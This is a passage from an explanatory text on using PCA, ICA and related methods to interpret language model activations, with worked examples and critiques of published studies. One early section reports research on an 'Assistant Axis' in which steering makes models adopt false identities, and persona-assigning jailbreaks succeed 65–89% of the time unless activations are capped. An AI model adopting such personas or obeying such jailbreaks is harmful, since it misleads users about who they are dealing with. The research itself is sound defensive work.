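In a more recent study, PCA led to a direction that changes how chatbots behave. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's activations differ between its usual assistant persona and other characters. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts per role.

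Another language model filtered out answers that were out of character. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers. They kept separate averages for answers in which the model fully played the role and answers in which it still mentioned being an AI. This gave 377 to 463 rows per model.

Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these averages, depending on the model. The models' activations also vary along other dimensions. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance, and the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the responses.

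The first component had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was very close to one end of this component and nearer the middle of the next nine. The roles' positions along the first component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, and the models agreed less on later components. All three models played the same roles, however, so some of this agreement may come from the choice of roles. With fewer fantastical characters, the first component might have been different.

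For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a direction that is simpler to define. They subtracted the average for the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen still introduced itself as Qwen without steering, but with steering it claimed to be a developer called Alex Carter with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful persona, which worked 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

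Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, which they call activation capping. It changes an activation h only if its dot product with the axis v is below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Take v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 5 and h = (2, 1). The dot product is 2, so the formula adds 3v and gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a dot product of exactly 5. An activation with a dot product of 7 would stay as it is. (Despite the name, the formula sets a minimum.)

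Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and chose these by comparing the same kinds of scores, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the models' behaviour depends on the axis, but other factors matter too. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, yet models playing demons gave more harmful answers.

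### The weekday circle

Truth and personas each corresponded to a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues studied prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Seven days and seven durations make 49 prompts, and the data matrix contains the activation at the day's token from each prompt. They did the same with months, using 144 prompts.

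In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the first two components arranged the days or months in a circle at many layers. Seven points placed at random around a circle have a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order, in either direction and from any starting day. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, although searching many layers and pairs of components makes coincidences more likely.

GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, which Engels and colleagues found by running PCA on groups of similar SAE features. But it can't do the task:

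| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers. In GPT-2, the structure is present but evidently isn't enough for calendar arithmetic.

To test the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe on the first five principal components to predict each day's position on a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is one-seventh of the way round, at (0.62, 0.78). They then moved the activation from one day's position to another's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other positions in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

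The circular intervention usually worked better than replacing the first five components with those from another prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing five components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest may still have encoded the original day.

These results show that the plane carries information about the day and that the models use this information, but not that the models add days by moving around the circle.

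### Circles that the model doesn't add with

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for where Llama-3.1-8B does the addition. They trained small subspaces of the residual stream so that swapping a subspace's contents between two prompts would swap one variable, such as the starting month. At the last token, the starting month and the number of months to add were both available just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer appeared just after it. But a probe couldn't reliably find the answer's circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

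The model seems to use ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the result from month prompts into prompts like "a+b=". The model then produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, including some where its answer was exactly 100 too high.

Two months after January and ten months after May are both March, but if the months are numbered from 1, the sums are 1 + 2 = 3 and 5 + 10 = 15. Moving around a twelve-month circle would lead to the same point in both cases. In the experiment, sums like these produced different numbers, which is strong evidence against the circular explanation at this layer.

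Circles also appear in addition, but with different periods. A circle of period 10 places the number n at an angle of 36n degrees, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position. Other circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 100, and together the circles identify the number. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero, about 0.2% of the layer, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

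The two studies are compatible because the model can use the weekday or month circle to identify which day or month the prompt mentions, and other structures to do the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in this detail, so other models may work differently.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Drawing a circle through seven points also suggests that positions between the points are meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was.

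Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, combined 22 clock times with seven days in sentences like "It was {time} on {day}." and ran PCA on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the day's token. The first component mostly reflected the time, and the second and third contained the weekday circle. Nearly all (99.8%) of the variation with time lay outside the circle's plane.

Time of day moved activations around the circle by up to 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. But phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far as time of day did.

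They then used prompts that ask for an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early–late direction that lies outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, while moving it in a random direction had almost no effect. So although the activation does move slightly around the circle, the model doesn't seem to use that movement to represent the time.

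Gupta and colleagues also used the norm of the Jacobian to measure how sensitive later layers are to small changes at each point. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day. Steering around the circle at layer 2 therefore changed the output in steps. Steering near the output changed it more smoothly, which may be why an earlier study concluded that the circle was continuous.

Averaging can also create points that match no real activation. If half the activations for an ambiguous sentence are near Monday and half are near Tuesday, their mean is between the two days, where there may be no activations. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, individual activations mostly stayed in the direction of one day and moved towards the centre.

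In 16-token excerpts from web text, activations for the same day of the week typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their average. Most of this scatter came from context shifting the activations for all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, the typical distance fell to 0.23 radii.

Weekdays are discrete, so these findings may not apply to colours or quantities. Low sensitivity is also an imperfect test, because part of the pattern came from the logits of the weekday names.

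### Maps learned from the prompt

The weekday circle comes from training, but models can also form new structures while processing a prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbours. The model had to continue the list with a word adjacent on the grid to the last one listed.

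Averaging each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens gave a data matrix with one row per word. After enough text, the first two principal components showed the grid in which the words were linked. When the words were linked in a ring instead, the components showed a ring.

The researchers also measured how close linked words were in the full activation space, because a plot can look more convincing than it should. They used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of linked words. For example, if three words form the chain A–B–C and their activations are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If the activations are at 0, 2 and 1 instead, it is 4 + 1 = 5. (The formula in the paper counts each link twice, which doubles both numbers.) The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

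The grid could appear without the model working out its overall shape. Words that are neighbours on the grid follow each other in the list, so an attention head that copies part of the previous word's vector would make neighbours' vectors more similar. PCA on the averages could then recover the grid from this local mixing alone.

In a preliminary intervention, Park and colleagues changed the words' positions along the components, and this affected the model's ability to choose valid next words. This suggests that the model uses some information in those components, though that information is not necessarily a map.

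When the words were the seven weekdays, linked in a ring in scrambled order, the first two components still showed a circle in the calendar order learned in training. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, so a plot of only the first two would have missed it. The model still did well on the task when given enough context, so the directions with the most variance weren't the most relevant to it.

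In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two graphs in the same prompt and found that the model represented both graphs at once, in orthogonal subspaces. Copying late-layer activations from one prompt into another almost completely transferred the model's preference for one graph. Steering along the difference between the graphs also shifted this preference, while control vectors of the same length and vectors made with shuffled labels did not. They conclude that the model probably both infers the graph and copies earlier transitions. These experiments are better evidence than the original plots that the model uses these representations, because the controls rule out the possibility that any sufficiently large change to the activations would have the same effect.

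But a model may be able to use such a map only in limited ways. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models form these representations reliably but often can't use them flexibly. A claim that a model uses a representation therefore has to specify the task.

### Counting characters on a line

The most complete account of a curved structure is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026, first published online in October 2025). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model has to compute this from tokens, with no visual layout.

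The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each number of characters since the last line break, which gave a matrix of 150 rows. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among these averages. In the first three components, the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix, with neighbouring counts next to each other.

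A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. The averages don't lie on a straight line, though, so a single direction doesn't fully capture the count. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, because one dimension would make nearby counts too hard to tell apart and a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful.

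In one test of the six-dimensional subspace, removing the leading components greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. The control, removing a random subspace of the same size, was fairly weak because a few random directions contain very little of an activation. It is more informative that the damage was largely limited to line breaks.

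In the second test, they changed the count without changing the text. To make the model treat 42 characters as c characters, they replaced each activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation for count c. They did this at three early layers and the last two tokens, adjusting the count for the earlier token. Making the change only within the six components was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break.

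They also found that some attention heads compare the current count with the line width by rotating the curve for one to line up with the curve for the other. In a simplified version, a count of c is a unit vector at c degrees and a width of w is a unit vector at w degrees. If a head's QK matrix rotates the count by 10 degrees, their dot product is cos(w − c − 10°), which is largest when 10 characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of the number of characters remaining.

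This is much stronger evidence than a curved plot alone, because changing the structure changes the output as expected and there is an explanation of how the model uses it. The work took considerable effort, though, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the geometric approach is harder when researchers don't know in advance which quantity to look for.

### Thirty components and vector algebra

While the counting study focused on one variable, *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* looked for directions that several tasks might use. Thirty components held 40–90% of the variance in its pooled activations. The models may not use these components, so later experiments in the paper tested whether they do.

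The prompts contained five examples of a task, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new question. For each component, the paper tried to predict the answer token's score from the scores of the question word and the separator between question and answer:

answer = α × question + β × separator + γ

For the three best components, the average R² was between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task. Shuffling the answers lowered it to 0.01 or 0.02. This drop rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the model solves the task by adding vectors. Shuffling breaks every connection between an answer and its question, including irrelevant ones such as their position in the prompt. A second control, which replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt, also gave values near 0.

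The paper then changed the last separator along either the three best or the three worst components, by the same amount in five middle or late layers. The table gives how often the model changed its answer, with the best components first:

| Model | Person and sport | Country and capital | Product and company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 100% / 10% | 100% / 25% | 100% / 16% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 100% / 9% | 96% / 8% | 100% / 18% |
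| GPT-J-6B | 98% / 12% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% / 2% | 72% / 0% | 9% / 6% |

The text says that changing the worst components didn't affect the answers, but the table shows effects of up to 25%. The difference between the best and worst components is still large, except for Gemma on products and companies.

In most cases, the output therefore depends on the best components. The evidence for vector algebra is weaker because the experiment counted any changed answer as a success. A more direct test would change the question word's score from the value for France to the value for Japan and check whether the answer changed from Paris to Tokyo.

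### PCA, differences of means and probes

Several of these studies had labels, such as true and false or assistant and other roles. With labels, one can find a direction without PCA, either by subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's or by training a linear probe. The three methods can give very different results.

Take two equally large groups with means (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Within each group, activations follow a normal distribution whose covariance matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). The covariance matrix of all the data together then has rows (2, 2) and (2, 5), with eigenvalues 6 and 1, so the first component explains 86% of the variance. If we classify activations by their dot product with each direction, using the midpoint between the groups as the cutoff, the accuracies are:

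| Method | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (1, 2) | 57% |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 84% |
| Best linear probe | (5, −2) | 99% |

PCA does badly because most of the variance is within the groups. The probe does best because it uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first.

The direction that best classifies two groups isn't necessarily the best one for steering. The difference of means here is (2, 0), and adding it to the first group gives that group the same mean as the second. To move the first coordinate equally far along the probe's direction, we would add (2, −0.8). Along the principal component, we would add (2, 4). Both also change the second coordinate, even though the groups have the same average there. The difference of means is therefore a sensible first choice for steering, although only an experiment can show how the change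 affects the model.

For the Assistant Axis, PCA and the difference of means give nearly the same direction, because the roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the assistant. Lu and colleagues found the two directions equally effective in their interventions. They recommend the difference of means for other models because the first component may not always correspond to the assistant. *The Geometry of Truth* reports that mass-mean probing, which is also based on means, identified truth directions better than other linear probes.

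Probes and differences of means find only what researchers choose to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without a map of the model's features, and made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for quantities the model didn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of line width and current position. PCA needs no labels for individual activations, so it can reveal structure that nobody had thought to label, like the scrambled weekday ring in the third and fourth components.

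PCA and differences between means also work well together. In the line-break experiment, PCA supplied the six-dimensional subspace, and the difference between two means determined where to move within it. This is more flexible than using a single steering vector, because the direction from 42 to 45 characters differs from the direction from 42 to 60.

Broader benchmarks of steering methods have reached conflicting conclusions about SAEs. *AxBench* (2025) uses a language model to write answers to instructions with and without a given concept, and concludes that even simple baselines steer better than SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform those baselines, based on tests on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it. A method's rank evidently depends on its setup, so researchers should compare candidate directions on their own model and concept, using steering vectors of equal length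 and a random direction as a control.

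## Where principal components mislead

In the two-group example, the first principal component explained most of the variance but barely separated the groups. PCA had worked as intended, because it finds the directions of greatest variance and doesn't use the group labels. In most of its other failures too, the components are correct but the researcher misinterprets them.

### Variance is not importance

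Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 3 or −3, the second is 1 or −1, and the next layer uses only the second. The variances are 9 and 1, so PCA ranks the irrelevant coordinate first, with 90% of the variance. The next layer can compensate for the second coordinate's smaller scale with a larger weight.

The same mismatch can occur between two features that a network does use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks computed both perfectly, even on inputs they hadn't seen in training.

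In *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept four.

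The 2024 paper also confirmed that the network used both features. Adding a vector for one feature could flip the network's answer about that feature on every input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature required a shorter vector, as expected if its two values are closer together.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and the gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a hard feature in many ways, which can spread its variance over several intermediate patterns. When the researchers also counted the variance from all these patterns, the gap disappeared.

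Rare features also had less variance, even when the network computed them perfectly. The 2024 paper suggests that networks learn common features earlier, but some of the difference in variance comes from rarity itself. A feature that is 1 in half of the data and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.25, while one that is 1 in only a tenth of the data has a variance of 0.09. Even if a network represented both equally strongly, the rare one would have about a third as much variance as the common one.

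A researcher can't correct for these biases by assuming that features that are harder to learn always have low variance. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn. Variance and importance may agree better in realistic settings. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of networks trained on photographs in which the simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions.

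The bias also affects comparisons between models. In the 2025 follow-up, a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked more similar to networks trained on easier tasks than to each other.

Researchers can check whether a component matters by removing it and measuring the KL divergence from the original output. They should test some components with little variance, and use prompts that require the feature they suspect is missing.

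### Components need not be features

Take two independent features, A and B, that are equally active and have directions 60° apart, at 0° and 60°. If each has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.75). Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and its eigenvectors point at 30° and 120°. Neither component is a feature:

| Active feature | Score on first component (30°) | Score on second component (120°) |
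|---|---|---|
| A, with strength 1 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| B, with strength 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The first component responds equally to both features, and the second contrasts them. If A means legal text and B means medical text, the texts that score highest on the first component will include both kinds. Someone reading them might label the component "professional writing", although the model has no such feature.

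PCA can't avoid this because its components, like singular vectors, must be orthogonal. Superposition makes the problem worse because there are more features than components.

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows feature directions that are not orthogonal. It assumes instead that the features vary independently, are not normally distributed, and do not outnumber the dimensions. It first centres and whitens the activations, which makes the directions of independent features orthogonal, then looks for the rotation that makes the scores as far from normal as possible.

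This works because a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to normal than the quantities themselves. Suppose A and B are each 0 on 90% of tokens, 1 on 5% and −1 on 5%. Each has an excess kurtosis of 7, but both principal components mix A and B equally, so their scores have an excess kurtosis of only 3.5. ICA would therefore recover the original features, returning 0° and 60° as the directions that represent them and −30° and 90° as the directions that detect them.

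ICA's assumption of independence can fail too. The two coordinates of a point on the weekday circle are uncorrelated but not independent, because a point at the far right of the circle can't also be at the top.

SAEs, which can have more directions than dimensions, assume instead that only a few features are active at a time. However, they share some of PCA's bias towards variance because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, they learn by reducing the squared error of the reconstruction. If the features are orthogonal, missing one with a variance of 9 adds nine times as much squared error as missing one with a variance of 1.

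### How ICA compares in practice

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran ICA on a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They then picked 50 components at random from each model and labelled them by hand.

They found a label for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. A second expert tested the 127 labels on new pairs of prompts, one that should activate the component and one that shouldn't. This expert judged 121 labels supported and the other six partly supported. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but 0.2 on a similar sentence about when to leave a dinner.

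The prompt tests are stronger evidence than lists of top texts, but nobody labelled principal components or random directions in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to ICA. ICA's criterion also favours components that are easy to label. The further a component's distribution was from normal, the less context the component tended to need, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.50. Many of the labels simply name a word or token, such as "after" or a semicolon.

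Liu and Han compared ICA with PCA on sparse probing. This test selects the few coordinates that best distinguish one class of text, such as world news, and trains a classifier on them. ICA consistently beat PCA and was competitive with public SAEs, which shows that ICA concentrates useful information in fewer coordinates. When both methods keep all the dimensions, a classifier that uses every coordinate should do about equally well with either, so PCA's lower scores on this test don't show that it loses the information.

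ICA and SAEs also found partly different directions. For the typical labelled component, the closest SAE direction had a cosine of 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model. For a random direction in GPT-2, the closest SAE direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so the overlap is greater than chance would produce.

PCA is designed to find the subspace that preserves the most variance, not individual features. That subspace can be right even when the individual components aren't. If the features at 0° and 60° were in a plane within a 768-dimensional space and little else varied, PCA would find the plane and only the axes would be wrong. The line-break experiments used PCA to find a subspace, without giving each component a meaning.

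PCA has an exact solution, as de Bodt and colleagues note. ICA has to search for one, and for some layers Liu and Han got a usable result only after relaxing the stopping rule or reducing the number of components. It therefore makes sense to use PCA to find a subspace and ICA or SAEs to look for features within it. A label that applies to only one principal component is worth testing by rotating the components within their subspace to see whether another direction fits the label better.

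### A few huge activations can dominate

One activation at a distance M from the mean of n activations adds about M²/n to the variance along its own direction. If 1,000 activations have 768 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 768. Replacing one of them with an activation of length 1,000, about 36 times the usual length, adds roughly 1,000 to that total. The first component then points almost exactly along that one token's activation and explains about 57% of the variance.

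Researchers call such outliers in language models massive activations. They often occur at the first token, though dropping that token didn't solve the problem in the Qwen model that Delisle and Tan tested. Collecting more texts doesn't reduce their influence, because each new text can contain another.

Outliers may also interfere with ICA, which depends on the variances when it whitens the activations. Liu and Han tried rescaling every activation to length 1 first and counted the layers of GPT-2 Small in which ICA then met its strict stopping rule:

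| Activations per layer | Layers out of 12, original lengths | Layers out of 12, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 |

Rescaling usually helped, though not at 100,000 activations. The experiment doesn't isolate massive activations as the cause, because rescaling changes the length of every token's activation vector.

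Rescaling does not always remove outliers from the first component either. In the earlier example, 1% of the activations were ten times as long as the rest, all pointed the same way and produced about half the variance. If the other activations point in random directions in 768 dimensions, rescaling cuts the outliers' share to about 1%. Any other direction has only about 0.13%, so the outliers still determine the first component. Real activations are less evenly spread, so another direction might have a larger share than the outliers.

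A simple check is to repeat the PCA without the 1% of activations with the largest norms. If the first component changes direction, the original component mostly described those outliers. Removing the outliers from the model itself, rather than just from the analysis, can severely damage its predictions.

Whether future models will have massive activations is uncertain, since Park, Lee and colleagues managed to train models without outlier coordinates.

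### Smooth data produce waves and horseshoes

Activations often have a natural order, such as layer, token position or training step, and neighbours in that order tend to be similar. PCA turns this similarity into curves that can be mistaken for a discovery.

Take a path of four points in which every step goes in a new direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones:

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1)

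The path never turns back, and no step is special. After centring, the points have these scores on the first two components, which explain 88% of the variance:

| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The first score rises steadily, while the second falls and then rises. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. Someone looking at the plot might conclude that the process has a middle phase, after which it partly returns to its starting state.

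A long random walk in many dimensions behaves the same way, because random steps are nearly orthogonal to each other. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed this case in a 2018 paper that compared random walks with neural network training. For a walk of T steps in a space with many more than T dimensions, the scores on component k closely follow a cosine wave,

cos(πkt/T)

where t is the step number. The component's share of the variance is about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Two components therefore explain about 76% of the variance in a process with no structure except that each point starts from the previous one. The second wave is a quadratic function of the first, since cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, which gives the plot its horseshoe shape.

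Waves also appear when the similarity of two positions depends only on the distance between them. For example, each position on a ring of four might have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the position opposite. The matrix of similarities has the eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1), which centring removes, and the eigenvectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The last two are waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and plotting one against the other puts the positions on a circle. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a general version for physical systems that look the same from every point of a grid. The variances in those systems are related to the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves.

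Shinn (2023) called such waves "phantom oscillations" because they can appear in the components of data that don't oscillate, and traced them to smoothness and to patterns that recur at shifted times or places. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that methods like PCA optimise particular statistics of the data, and the result needn't match the most intuitive explanation. Economists face a related problem with series in which the effects of a shock last a long time. Such series can seem related when they aren't, as Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*.

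Several curves found in language models have the shapes that smooth data would produce. If neighbouring weekdays have similar activations and the week has no special starting point, PCA will arrange the days in a circle. Smoothness could also produce the twisting curve of character counts, so the evidence that the model uses either shape comes from the interventions.

The usual checks don't catch this problem. A second smooth dataset gives the same waves, so they will seem to replicate on held-out data. Parallel analysis shuffles each coordinate separately, which destroys the smoothness, so the waves explain much more variance than the components of the shuffled data. A random walk with the same step sizes as the real data is a better null model.

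Researchers can also run PCA on the steps between neighbouring points. In the four-point example, the three steps are orthogonal and equally long, so they show no preferred direction.

A third check is to analyse a longer or shorter stretch of training. In a random walk, the bottom of the horseshoe is always near the middle, at step 500 of 1,000 or step 1,000 of 2,000. If it marks a real change in the model, it should stay at the same training step. Real stages of development can also produce a horseshoe, so the shape alone doesn't rule them out.

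### A summary can match the model only on familiar data

Researchers sometimes keep a few components, confirm that the simplified model gives the same answers as the original, and then interpret only those components. This approach can fail on new data.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a + b is positive. In familiar texts, a is 3 or −3 and b is 0.1 or −0.1. The component along a explains 99.9% of the variance, and dropping b never changes the answer. In new texts, a is 1 or −1 and b is 2 or −2, so the model without b is wrong whenever a and b have opposite signs, which is half the time if the signs are independent.

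*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports such failures in small transformers trained to close brackets correctly. The training texts had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers applied SVD to the second layer's queries and keys from 1,000 training texts and kept only the leading directions.

The simplified model kept four of the 32 dimensions and made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. The leading directions seemed to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but miss finer differences.

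Simplification can also make a model seem to generalise better than it does. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, the simplified model slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested brackets.

They then trained larger models, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the code. Reducing one head, apparently an induction head, from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. However, Java code with deeper nesting than in training showed no clear gap, so new data doesn't always cause a failure.

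These models were far smaller than current language models, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. In 2024 experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, keeping only the leading components removed the hard feature first, which suggests a mechanism for the effect. The experiments aren't a replication, because they used a different kind of network and didn't test the simplified version on a new kind of data.

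Friedman and colleagues suggest that computing the components from more varied data might reduce the gap, but this wouldn't help with features that matter despite having little variance. Researchers should therefore compare the simplified model's predictions with the original model's on kinds of text they didn't use to compute the components. Comparing only average accuracy could hide the problem, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

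## How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

A PCA plot hides any differences along later components. t-SNE and UMAP instead arrange points in the plane so that near neighbours in activation space stay near each other. De Bodt and colleagues compared these methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into 768-dimensional vectors. The first two principal components explained less than 7% of the variance and gave a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP both showed clusters for topics such as mathematics and video games. (The topic colours came from clustering the UMAP plot itself, so they aren't an independent check on it.)

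### From distances to probabilities

t-SNE comes from van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It centres a normal distribution (a Gaussian) on each activation x_i and uses it to turn distances into affinities, the probabilities of picking each other activation as a neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The affinities are a softmax in which nearer points have higher logits. Suppose point A has two neighbours, B at squared distance 1 and C at squared distance 4, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are 0.368 and 0.018, so the affinities are 0.953 for B and 0.047 for C.

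The width σ_i differs from point to point, and the perplexity setting determines it:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy, in bits, of the point's affinities. For A it is 0.275, which gives a perplexity of 1.21, so A effectively has little more than one neighbour. If 2σ² were 10, the affinities would be 0.574 and 0.426, and the perplexity would be 1.98. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole dataset, and t-SNE searches for the width at each point that produces it. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend values between 5 and 50, and most software uses 30 by default.

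Because the widths adapt, the affinities don't reflect how spread out a region is. If B and C were at squared distances 100 and 400, t-SNE would choose 2σ² = 100 and the affinities would again be 0.953 and 0.047. Adding the same constant to both squared distances also leaves the affinities unchanged, just as adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. This helps in high dimensions, where distances tend to be similar.

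t-SNE then combines the affinities from both ends of each pair, where n is the number of points:

p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Suppose the dataset contains only C, A and B, at −2, 0 and 1 on a line. With a perplexity of 1.21, every point gives its nearest neighbour 0.953 and the other point 0.047. The combined affinities are

- p_AB = (0.953 + 0.953) / 6 = 0.318
- p_AC = (0.047 + 0.953) / 6 = 0.167
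- p_BC = (0.047 + 0.047) / 6 = 0.016

A is C's nearest neighbour, which raises p_AC even though C is not A's nearest neighbour. Without this step, an isolated point could have tiny affinities with every other point, so its position on the map would hardly affect the loss.

### The crowding problem

The map has its own affinities, which depend on the positions y_i in the plane:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

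The formula uses a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, used normal distributions in both the original space and the map, and points tended to crowd towards the middle of its maps.

SNE maps run clusters together because of what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, so if points are evenly spread, there are 1,023 between one and two radii away for every point within one radius. In the plane, the same ring has room for only three at the same density. A map that keeps the nearest points at the right distance therefore has to put most of the moderately distant ones too far out. Each of these points then pulls slightly inwards, and the many small pulls together crush the clusters into each other.

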